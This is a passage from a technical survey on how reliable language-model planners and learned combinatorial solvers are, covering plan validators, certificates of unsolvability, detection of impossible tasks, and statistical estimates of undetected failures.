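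*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports much worse results. The four models it tested failed in most cases, even though the plans had only 2 to 30 actions. Some ways of prompting and organizing the models cost 20 to 30 times as much as others without improving average success. The study concludes that planning performance depends mainly on the underlying model, so a good result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that a cheaper model in the same product will plan well.

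### Invalid plans and missing plans

Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. Corrêa and colleagues don't report how often it produced an invalid plan for these tasks and how often it produced none. A user without a validator would have received the invalid plans as finished plans.

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) reports the two outcomes separately for nine older models on 93 competition problems. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking did best, both with 63.4%. Two Gemini models sometimes returned no plan because they reached their output limit, while o1 sometimes returned none because it had concluded that no solution existed. A classical planner solved all but two of the problems, so that conclusion can rarely have been right.

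Goebel and Zips also measured the share of planned actions that could be carried out. It was 73.4% for o1 and 51.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, even though the two models solved the same number of problems. A robot that executes a plan without checking it first may do a good deal of work before it reaches an illegal step.

In the October 2026 study of four models, the most frequent failure was an action whose preconditions did not hold. The agents could have inspected the current state before acting but tended not to. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) reports how often models that act through software tools ended a turn with an invalid plan after one chance to repair it. This happened in 23% of turns with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini.

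A validator would catch all of these, but it would miss valid plans that take extra steps or change things in the wrong order. In the same paper, a system that searched for its plans did 9.8 percentage points better than the language model even on tasks where the model never produced an invalid plan. Much of the gap in one group of tasks came from these valid but flawed plans. The 9.8 points are only a rough guide, because the tasks where every plan was valid are not a random sample.

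*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reports refusals separately from invalid plans. If more studies did this, it would be easier to estimate how often a model returns an invalid plan without warning.

### How errors add up in long plans

A common argument against long plans from language models is that small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, the probability that it gets all 1,000 steps of a plan right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99% accuracy per step, the probability is about 0.004%.

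Under the same assumptions, a tester can extrapolate from short tasks. A model that solves 95% of 20-step tasks is about 99.74% accurate per step, so it should solve about 28% of 500-step tasks and 8% of 1,000-step tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues observed several valid plans of more than 500 steps, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729. With 99% accuracy per step, a plan of that length would succeed about once in 35 million attempts, so GPT-5 must have been far more accurate than that on this task. With 99.9% accuracy, it would succeed about 18% of the time. The long plans are compatible with independent errors, as long as the errors are very rare.

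Assuming that errors are independent and never corrected is probably too pessimistic. A reasoning model can find and fix mistakes before it writes its final plan, and some mistakes don't make the plan fail. For example, an elevator that stops at an unnecessary floor wastes a step but can still deliver everyone.

Errors also tend to cluster. Many long plans repeat a short routine, such as fetching a passenger and taking them to their floor. A model that gets the routine right may produce hundreds of correct steps in a row, while one that gets a rule wrong will break it repeatedly. For example, 100 errors across 100 tasks of 1,000 steps each give an average accuracy of 99.9% per step. If the errors fall at random, about 37 tasks will be free of them, compared with 60 if the errors all fall in the same 40 tasks.

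The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to its risk. A plan of 1,000 repetitive steps may be safer than a 100-step Sokoban plan, where one bad push can't be undone. The arithmetic is still a reason not to assume that a model with a good record on short plans will keep it on long ones.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail once puzzles become complex enough. They tested models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, at increasing sizes. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew.

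Alex Lawsen replied that part of the collapse came from the test. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens per move, that is about 164,000 tokens, above the experiment's limit of 64,000.

The test set also contained puzzles with no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the scoring counted every answer as a failure, including a correct statement that the puzzle can't be solved.

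These objections don't explain all of the results, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already dropped at sizes whose solutions fitted within the limit. La Malfa and colleagues still list the Tower of Hanoi among the puzzles where language models struggle even on small instances. But GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps is longer than the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs, so the number of steps alone can't be what stops a newer model at that size.

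## Which wrong answers a check can detect

The impossible river crossings in *The Illusion of Thinking* show that some answers are much harder to check than others. Anyone can check a list of moves by making them, but confirming that a puzzle can't be solved means ruling out every possible list of moves. The table sorts a solver's claims by what would confirm them.

| Claim | Evidence | Cost of checking |
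|---|---|---|
| This assignment satisfies the formula | The assignment | One pass through the clauses |
| This plan reaches the goal | The plan | One step per action |
| This solution is at most 10% worse than the best | A bound on the best possible value | Usually low, once someone has found a good enough bound |
| No solution exists | A proof | Can grow exponentially with the instance |

A validator can check an assignment or a plan directly against the problem, so it doesn't matter whether a classical solver, a neural network or a guess produced it. Validators can contain mistakes themselves, but Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point to validators that researchers have proved correct for classical planning and for temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap.

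### Proofs that no solution exists

A complete SAT solver can log its work. Each time it learns a clause from a contradiction, it writes the clause to a file, usually in a format called DRAT, and a separate checker later goes through the file in order. In the simplest case, the checker assumes that every literal in the clause is false and follows the values this forces. If that leads to a contradiction, the clause must hold. For the eight-clause formula from the start, the log needs only four lines:

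1. *a* or *b*
2. *a*
3. *b*
4. the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy

For lines 1 and 2, the checker reaches the same contradictions the solver reached when it learned these clauses in the earlier example. For line 3, it assumes that *b* is false, and since *a* is now known to be true, clauses 5 and 6 conflict. With *a* and *b* both true, clauses 7 and 8 conflict, which confirms line 4. The checker never has to guess, and it doesn't need the reasons for the solver's guesses.

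These logs can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a SAT proof of about 200 terabytes.

NeuroSAT doesn't produce a proof log, so if it labels a formula "unsatisfiable", the general way to confirm this is to run a complete solver, which makes the network's label unnecessary. A language model can write out an argument, but a program can check it only if it is in a formal language.

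One kind of certificate that a planning task is unsolvable describes a set of states. A program confirms that the initial state is in the set, that no action leads out of the set, and that the set contains no goal state. Suppose a robot has to carry balls to another room, but at the start neither of its grippers is free and neither holds a ball. The set contains every state in which this is still true and all the balls are in the room where they started. The robot can't pick up a ball without a free gripper, and it can't put one down without holding one. It can change rooms, but the resulting state is still in the set. No state in the set has a ball in the other room, so the task is unsolvable.

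Other tasks may have no such short argument. Wang and Abdulaziz note that, unless NP equals PSPACE, certificates of unsolvability and proofs that a plan is optimal can both be exponentially long in the worst case. They add that certificates designed by Eriksson and colleagues can be short for large classes of classical planning tasks.

Wang and Abdulaziz's own system handles temporal tasks, such as mending fuses in a dark cellar while a match burns. A fast, unverified program does the search and produces a certificate, which a verified program then checks. A mistake in the search may lead the checker to reject the certificate, but it can't make the checker accept a false proof. The system first translates the planning task into another formal language, and they verified this translation as well, because an error there could make the certificate a correct proof about the wrong problem.

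### Bounding the gap of a vertex cover

Showing that a solution is close to the best requires a bound on how good the best could be. For vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, a matching gives a simple bound. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. Every cover must include at least one end of each edge in the matching, and these nodes are all different, so a matching of *m* edges proves that every cover has at least *m* nodes.

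Suppose a network returns a cover of 520 nodes, and the graph has a matching of 400 edges. The smallest cover has at least 400 nodes, so the network's cover is at most 30% larger than necessary. The true gap may be much smaller.

A program can find a matching by going through the edges in any order and keeping each one that shares no node with those already kept. The ends of the kept edges also form a cover, because the program would have kept any edge that touched none of them. This cover has 2*m* nodes, which is at most twice the minimum, so a few lines of code can guarantee a factor of two on every graph with no training.

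Some bounds are much tighter than others. In the graph made from the eight-clause formula, each literal appears as often as its opposite, so edges between opposite literals can pair up the 24 nodes in a matching of 12 edges. If a network returns a cover of 18 nodes, this matching proves only that the cover is at most 50% too large. But every cover needs at least two nodes from each of the eight triangles, or at least 16, which lowers the worst-case gap to 12.5%. The smallest cover has 17 nodes, so the true gap is about 6%. Raising the bound from 16 to 17 requires a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, because a cover of 16 nodes exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

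A good bound for a cover can be useless for the independent set formed by the nodes outside it. In the same graph, the cover that contains all 24 nodes is within a factor of two of the minimum, but it leaves an independent set with no nodes.

A computer can also quickly find a lower bound on the length of the best tour. Deleting one link from a tour leaves a network that still joins all the cities, so the shortest network that joins them is never longer than the best tour. If that network measures 80 km and a learned solver's tour measures 100 km, the solver's tour is at most 25% longer than the best one. More complex bounds usually come within about 1% of the best tour's length, so a dispatcher can often tell whether a plausible-looking route is poor.

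### Why no fast solver can guarantee better than a factor of two

Until October 2026, nobody had proved that two was the best factor a fast method could guarantee for vertex cover. Fast methods could already guarantee two, and *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives the best earlier hardness result as the square root of two, about 1.41. For factors between 1.41 and two, the answer depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Khot and Regev showed in 2008 that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any factor below two is NP-hard, as *No Small Linear Program Approximates Vertex Cover Within a Factor 2 − ɛ* recounts.

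In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of either determines the value of the other. For example, if the variables are hours on a clock, a constraint might require *y* to be three hours after *x*. Checking whether all the constraints can hold at once is easy, because choosing a value for one variable fixes the value of every variable connected to it. The unique games conjecture is that, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from games in which hardly any can.

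OpenAI released a proof by one of its models on October 6, 2026. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof converts 3-SAT formulas into such games. A companion paper proves the vertex cover result without using the conjecture, even for simple unweighted graphs. Another proves that for Max-Cut, a fast method from 1995 already achieves the best possible guarantee, about 87.8% of the largest cut, and that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

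So unless P equals NP, no fast solver, learned or classical, can guarantee covers within 1.99 times the minimum on every graph. A fast program also can't always prove that its cover is within that factor, because it would then be such a solver. For any fast solver and any fast way of computing bounds, there must therefore be graphs where the proven gap is close to 100%, even if the cover is excellent. But this is a worst-case result, and the proven gap on a particular graph can be far lower, like the 12.5% above.

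The proof is also a good example of a certificate. The day after its release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human appeared to have understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But the proof has a version in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, so a computer can check it even if no one can follow the paper.

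### Agents tested against hidden formal models

Ten of the 50 tasks in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the October 2026 study of four models discussed earlier, have no valid plan, usually because of a small change such as removing the only truck in the destination city. Each task has a hidden formal model that determines whether an action is legal, whether the goal has been reached and whether a plan exists. The language model receives only a description in ordinary English. Some tasks are classics such as Blocksworld, while others involve assigning network traffic to servers or patients to hospital beds.

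The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was trained for long reasoning. In the offline tests, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online tests, it acted step by step and had tools to inspect the current state. An illegal action ended the run.

GPT-4o had the best offline result on the 40 solvable tasks, 78%, when it reasoned in writing first. It also had the best online result, 40%. The tasks don't explain this drop, because an online agent could have used four calls to get the full description, made a complete plan as in the offline tests and then carried it out. Instead, the agents committed to one action at a time and inspected the current state before only 7.3% of actions.

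Of the failed offline plans for solvable tasks, 89% contained an illegal action. A validator would reject these plans, and the ones that never reach the goal, before any action was carried out. Online, the failure is detected only when the agent attempts the illegal action. By then, the agent may already have transferred two patients and left two dirty beds.

The models recognized that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 runs. Of these successes, 22 were offline, and 13 of those were on a single task, in which a robot can never pick up a ball. When the models failed online, they usually took an illegal action. A validator will catch these failures, because every plan for an unsolvable task is invalid. But a rejected plan doesn't show that the task is impossible, so the user may keep asking for another one.

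The opposite mistake, calling a solvable task unsolvable, happened once in 1,440 runs. It is the only one of these failures that a validator can't detect, because there is no plan to check. A validator can therefore catch almost all of these older models' errors.

### Newer models and impossible tasks

Reasoning models are more willing to declare a task impossible, and they are sometimes wrong. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 recognized 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks as unsolvable and returned a full plan, which could not be valid, for 54%. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, o1 recognized only 16% of the unsolvable ones and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

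Much newer models do far better on everyday problems. In *BANGLAPLAN*, Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) wrote 1,000 planning problems in Bangla, 256 of which have no solution. In one, a student has to spend 10 minutes printing an admission card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel 25 minutes to an exam. The student can arrive by 8:35 at the earliest, so the problem has a solution if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30.

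The table shows how often four model configurations recognized impossible problems and how often they wrongly called a solvable problem impossible. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, give the share of "impossible" verdicts that are wrong, first in the benchmark and then if only one request in 100 were impossible.

| Model | Impossible problems recognized | Solvable problems called impossible | Wrong verdicts, benchmark | Wrong verdicts, 1 in 100 |
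|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% | 2% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 90.2% | 2.0% | 6% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 64.1% | 41.0% | 65% | 98% |

Even GPT-6.1 Sol would be wrong in nearly half of its "impossible" verdicts if impossible requests were that rare. A company that dropped every request the model labeled impossible would lose many that it could have met, and no validator would detect these errors.

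Impossible problems may also be easier to recognize in the benchmark than they usually are. Masud and colleagues made each one by changing a single quantity, deadline or rule, so the reason it is impossible can often be stated in one line, as in the exam example. A roster can be impossible because dozens of rules interact, with no single conflict that explains why.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, found that how well models recognize unsolvable problems varies widely by problem type. Google's Gemini 3 recognized 98% of graphs with no Hamiltonian cycle but only 21% of competition mathematics problems with a planted contradiction, although it solved 95% of the ordinary competition problems. A solver can search the graph puzzles systematically, whereas a contradictory mathematics problem can look like a solvable one. Across all the problems, Gemini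 3 recognized 84.1% of the unsolvable ones, and GPT-5.1, on a low reasoning setting, recognized 66.6%.

Training can improve a model's ability to detect unsolvable problems. Peng and colleagues raised a small model's detection rate from 38.8% to 87.5% by including such problems in its training and rewarding it for identifying them. Models trained without unsolvable problems did not learn to detect them.

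In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested tool-using models on 400 tasks they should refuse. How often the models refused depended heavily on what was wrong with the task.

| Reason the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool is missing | 75% | 65% | 16% |
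| Images or video are inaccessible | 89% | 16% | 53% |

A plan that relies on a missing tool fails as soon as the agent calls that tool, so the mistake is easy to notice. Mistakes caused by missing information are harder to notice, because a model can invent a plausible date or address, and the finished plan may pass every check until someone goes to the wrong place.

A model that solves tasks well may not be good at recognizing impossible ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues doesn't show how it would respond to a task that no plan can solve. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) measured both abilities in agents that use tools and found that no model was best at both.

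A high detection rate can also be misleading. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems about people's preferences, some of which have no solution. Some models scored well on the unsolvable problems only because they tended to answer "no solution" to any problem, especially types that seemed harder. When the instructions no longer mentioned an empty answer as an option, most models' detection rates fell sharply. A test therefore needs solvable and unsolvable tasks of similar difficulty, and a scheduling tool needs to give the model an explicit way to report that no schedule exists.

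### When the formal model is wrong

A validator checks a plan against a formal model, which someone has to write and may get wrong. Suppose a customer asks for two packages to go to London, but the formal goal lists only one. A plan that leaves the other package in Paris is then valid, and the mistake will go unnoticed until the customer complains. Sun and Meel's system, which translated SAT puzzles for a solver, made errors of this general kind in 6% of its formulas.

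*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors pass the usual checks. A language model wrote a task file from a plain-English description and a correct domain file. The system accepted the task file only if it was well formed, a planner found a plan, a validator approved the plan, and a language model acting as a critic judged that the task matched the description. If the file failed, the first model had up to two more attempts, with feedback.

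For three classical domains, a program could test whether the new task meant the same as the original. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, the system accepted 30 of 60 tasks from one collection, and at least 14 of those differed in meaning from the original. With GPT-5.5, it accepted all 59 tasks that finished, and 4 of them differed. With Claude Opus 4.7, it accepted all 60, and none differed. On a second collection, every task from the two stronger models meant the same as the original.

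Tasks with numbers and durations look much worse, but the measurements are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5's formal tasks passed all the checks in 98.3% of these cases but matched the original in only 6.7%. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. A match required identical objects, facts and objective, so some of the mismatches may be harmless. Others are real errors, such as missing starting quantities or a missing or incorrect objective. If the formal task omits the instruction to minimize fuel, the planner can return a wasteful route, and the validator will accept it.

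Feedback from the checks doesn't always bring a task closer to what the user meant. In one set of classical domains, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's tasks that matched the original fell from 66.7% on the first attempt to 56.7% after the repairs. The planner and validator can show whether a task has a plan, but not whether it matches what the user meant.

These results probably understate the problem in ordinary use. Rosa and colleagues say that most of their descriptions were fairly formal and close in structure to the task file. Real requests are vaguer, and someone also has to write the domain file, which was provided in these tests. If that file wrongly allows a truck to drive on a closed road, the check will accept plans that use it.

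### Models that check their own answers

Where no formal check exists, a language model can act as a critic and review the answer. For the translation errors above, the critic was the only automatic check that compared the task with its description. Rosa and colleagues audited its judgments on 24 tasks by hand and agreed with 13 of them. The critic had accepted 12 tasks, including 3 that did not match their descriptions, and had rejected 8 that did match. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, so a stronger model might do better.

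In early research on plans, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that language models made their plans worse by criticizing them, while feedback from a reliable external verifier made the plans better. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* cites this result and tests a version of its online agent in which a second copy of the same model reviews each action before the agent carries it out.

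The reviewer did not improve the results. Illegal actions ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it, while token use rose by a factor of 1.8. The share of runs that used up their call budget rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected action counted as a call. On the unsolvable tasks, the plain agent recognized that no plan existed 5 times in 40, while the agent with a reviewer never did.

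The reviewer had the same record of events as the agent and could not inspect the current state. If the agent wrongly treated a bed as clean, the reviewer had no new information to correct the mistake. A validator keeps its own record of the state, so it doesn't inherit the agent's mistake.

Self-checking can still improve the average answer, although a model's approval doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Sun and colleagues report that revising a complete plan helped models considerably, but revising single decisions helped less and could replace a right choice with a wrong one. A language model judged most of the plans, so the results may overrate plans that only look good. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often reject faulty proof steps when shown them separately, which suggests that a model can catch some of its own errors, at least when it checks one step at a time.

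Masud and colleagues used a model more cautiously when they built their benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 solved every problem without seeing the reference answer, and people investigated each case where its answer differed from the reference. This can expose a mistake in either answer, but it can't detect a mistake shared by the model and the person who wrote the problem, because their answers then agree.

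## Estimating how many failures will go undetected

To forecast how many wrong answers will slip past the checks, a user needs the number of decisions, the share of them in each hardness class, the solver's error rate in that class, and the share of those errors that the checks miss. A hardness class is a group of instances on which the solver has a similar error rate, such as rosters with hardly any spare staff. For each class, the expected number of silent failures is

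decisions × share in the class × error rate × share of errors missed,

and the total is the sum over all classes.

The following numbers are invented. A company's solver makes 10,000 decisions a day, 2% of them on hard instances. The solver is wrong on 0.1% of the easy instances and 30% of the hard ones, and the checks miss 10% of the errors.

| | Decisions | Wrong answers | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
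| Ordinary day, easy | 9,800 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary day, hard | 200 | 60 | 6.0 |
| Tight day, easy | 6,000 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Tight day, hard | 4,000 | 1,200 | 120 |

On the ordinary day, the solver is right 99.3% of the time and about 7 failures go undetected. On the tight day, 40% of the instances are hard and about 121 failures go undetected, even though the solver and the checks are the same.

A long-run average can be the same with or without such days. If one day in 20 is like the tight day and the other 19 have no hard instances, 2% of all instances are still hard, and the average is still 7 undetected failures a day. But the tight day has 121 undetected failures, while each of the other days has one.

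The share of errors that checks miss can also change, because it depends on the kinds of error the solver makes. A validator can't detect when the solver wrongly reports that no plan exists. If the solver makes this error more often on tight days, and the checks miss 30% of its errors on hard instances instead of 10%, about 361 failures go undetected.

### When hard instances become common

A jump from 2% to 40% is plausible when an event such as a surge in orders, a wave of sick leave, or power line failures during a heatwave uses up the slack in many instances at once. A hospital with 60 nurses for 50 shifts has many valid rosters, but with 51 nurses it may have only a few, and they may be hard to find.

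But tighter constraints can also make instances easy. With 45 nurses for 50 shifts of one nurse each, counting proves that no roster exists. Random formulas well above the satisfiability threshold are similarly easy. In Verma's tests with about 60 variables, the classical solver Glucose typically reached only 43.5 contradictions before it refuted a random formula with a density of 6. It needed 5,550 for an expander formula, which has less than half that density.

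Instances that become easy in this way may not be easier for a learned solver. Verma's language models performed among their worst on the dense random formulas, so on a day when most requests are impossible, a complete solver might prove this quickly while a language model gives wrong answers. Tight instances may also differ from the training data. Thyssens and colleagues found that routing networks remain sensitive to such shifts, while the classical heuristics they tested were robust. The error rate within a class could therefore rise along with the share of hard instances.

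The evidence that tightening makes instances harder comes mostly from random problems. No published study seems to have measured how often a solver fails on one organization's instances as its slack shrinks. The 40% in the example is therefore a stress-test scenario, not a prediction. A company can run such a test by removing vehicles or staff from past instances and comparing its solver's answers with those of a complete solver.

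### What a clean test shows

If a solver fails on a fraction *p* of instances, it passes all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if a solver passes all *n* tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, meaning that a solver with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

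After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At 10,000 decisions a day, that allows up to 30 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure among the *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

The bound holds only for instances from the same source as the tests, so a clean result from ordinary days gives no bound for tight ones. The tests also have to be independent, so 100 small variations on each of ten rosters do not count as 1,000 tests. If a developer fixes the failures and reruns the same tests, a clean result no longer supports the bound.

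Rare kinds of instance can easily be missing from a test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a kind making up a fraction ε of all instances is absent from *m* tests but appears at least once in *N* decisions:

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

Suppose such a kind makes up one in 10,000 instances, the tester runs 1,000 tests, and the solver then makes 10,000 decisions a day. The probability that this kind is absent from the tests but appears on the first day of use is 57%. The probability that it is absent from the tests but appears within the first week is 90%.

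This matters most when failures on the rare instances are also expensive. Suppose an undetected failure usually costs €50 but costs €1 million on this rare kind, which has the same error rate and missed share as the hard class. The rare kind would cause an undetected failure only about once a month, but those failures would cost an average of €30,000 a day, compared with about €350 a day for all the others. A tester who only counts failures would give this kind almost no weight.

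### Sampling by hardness class

A tester can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing how many to take from each class. Of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions in the example, about 20 are hard. If the solver fails on 6 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on hard instances runs from about 12% to 54%, and the forecast for the tight day ranges from 48 to 217 undetected failures on hard instances. If the tester instead picks 500 hard instances and the solver fails on 150, the interval narrows to between 26% and 34%, and the forecast to between 104 and 136.

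The easy class still needs many tests because it is so large. Even if tests on 500 easy instances find no failures, the class's error rate could be 0.6%, which would mean about six undetected failures on an ordinary day, as many as the hard class causes. A standard rule from survey sampling sets each class's number of tests in proportion to its share of decisions times √(*e*(1 − *e*)), where *e* is a rough guess at its error rate. Under this rule, the hard class gets 23% of the tests for the ordinary day and 91% for the tight day.

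Once the tester has an error rate for each class, they can make a forecast for any other mix of instances without running new tests. The same approach works for costly instances. If the tester collects 300 of the rare kind above, from old records if necessary, and the solver passes them all, they can put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for that kind.

It is harder to find classes that separate an individual solver's failures from its successes. Verma's results suggest that classes borrowed from classical solvers may not work, because neither clause density nor Glucose's conflict count reliably predicted the language models' errors. For graph neural networks, Skenderi's score combining curvature and density compares whole collections of formulas, but the paper doesn't test whether it can identify which formulas within a collection the network will get wrong. A company could instead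 group its past instances by size, spare capacity or number of machines out of service, and keep the groupings where measured error rates differ between groups.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain instances on which the solver nearly failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict rare harmful outputs. For each test query, they estimated the probability of the model producing the unwanted output. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

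In their model, the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst instance in 100 fails in 0.1% of runs (10⁻³) and the worst in 1,000 fails in 1% (10⁻²), the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives 10⁻¹·³³, or about 4.6%, for the worst in 10,000, and doing so once more gives about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

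Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to show that a test with no failures is no reassurance, but not to predict a precise number of failures. They did not test planners, and the method needs a solver whose answers vary between runs. It also assumes that the problems in testing and in use come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* adds that such a smooth curve misses failures on a separate, rare kind of instance if the tests include no instances of that kind.

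### What a warning signal would have to do

If a signal could identify answers likely to be wrong, the company could send those problems to a slower, more reliable solver. Suppose the signal flags 90% of the wrong answers that pass the checks and 10% of the right ones. On the ordinary day, it would cut undetected failures from 7 to 0.7, but it would flag about 1,000 answers, of which only about six would be wrong.

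Sending all 200 hard instances to the slower solver would remove six of the seven failures with a fifth as many runs. A signal is therefore most useful when nobody can tell in advance which instances are hard, or when there are too many hard instances to run the slower solver on all of them.

### Confidence

The strongest guarantee comes from a network that monitors a classical solver. Exact solvers often find the best solution long before they can prove that it is the best. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) trains a network to predict, from the solver's current state, the gap between its current solution and the best one. It then uses solved instances to choose how small the predicted gap must be before the solver stops, so that the answer is within 0.1% of the best with 95% probability. Stopping early gave speedups of more than 60% on five of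 six problem families, and 8% on the sixth.

The method needs solved instances from the source it will be used on, so it can't help with problems that are still too hard to solve. The 95% guarantee is also an average over all instances. If 2% of them are hard, the network could be wrong about every hard one and the guarantee would still hold. Calibrating each hardness class separately would give each class its own guarantee, if there are enough solved instances in each.

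NeuroSAT's confidence is reliable only for "satisfiable" verdicts, which the user can check anyway. Selsam and colleagues found that these verdicts are nearly always right when its confidence is high. Its "unsatisfiable" verdicts all have low confidence, so a confidence threshold would flag either all of them or none.

*Neural Solver Selection for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) uses confidence to decide when to run several networks on an instance instead of one. This is a sensible use of extra computation, but the confidence is about which network will do best, so it could be high even when all of them do badly.

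Stated confidence has been a poor predictor of success for language models that act over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

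Lin and colleagues also show that an agent's confidence can be accurate at each step but inaccurate for the whole task, because errors can cluster, as in the long plans discussed earlier. If an agent is 90% confident at each of ten steps, and right 90% of the time at each, it completes the task without an error in 35% of runs when its errors are independent, but in 90% of runs when they all fall in the same 10%.

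### Disagreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to run a model several times and distrust its answer if the runs disagree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The main comparison used two sizes of the open model Qwen3, which can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times.

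Two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on, for both model sizes and on all five sets of questions. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. On one multiple-choice test, it rose from 59% to 77%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, but the remaining ones were harder to spot by comparing answers.

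Agreement was still a useful signal. A common measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%. For the smaller model with reasoning, this probability was 92% on the main set of mathematics problems and 81% on the other four sets. Without reasoning, it was 95% and 87%.

It is uncertain how well this method carries over to planning. Two runs may return different plans that are both valid, so a difference between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. The method is better suited to claims that no plan exists, which a validator can't check. If one run returns "impossible" and another returns a valid plan for the same task, the first answer must be wrong. But repeating the question won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

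The probabilities a model assigns to its own words were less dependable. Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer counted in the answer's favour without reasoning but against it with reasoning, so a rule tuned in one mode could make predictions worse in the other. Althoubi also used such signals to weight the votes of the eight runs, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

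### Unfamiliar instances

Distance from the training data could help predict errors on individual instances, since networks tend to fail on unfamiliar ones. But there seem to be no published measurements of how well it predicts them for learned routing, SAT or scheduling solvers. Instance size, the simplest measure of distance, is unreliable on its own, as the routing network DIFUSCO's uneven gaps in the FrontierCO tests showed.

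The closest evidence comes from robots. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its network also spreads probability across many different actions. The method predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either condition held caused many more false alarms, partly because robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations. A similar combination might work for a routing network, which also assigns probabilities to its next choices, but someone would have to test it.

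### Abstention

A solver that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong would turn silent failures into visible ones. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, only one of the older models' 974 failures on solvable tasks was a refusal to give a plan. When these models called a task unsolvable, they were right 32 times out of 33. They had no option to say that they didn't know, so the test doesn't show whether they would have used that option sensibly.

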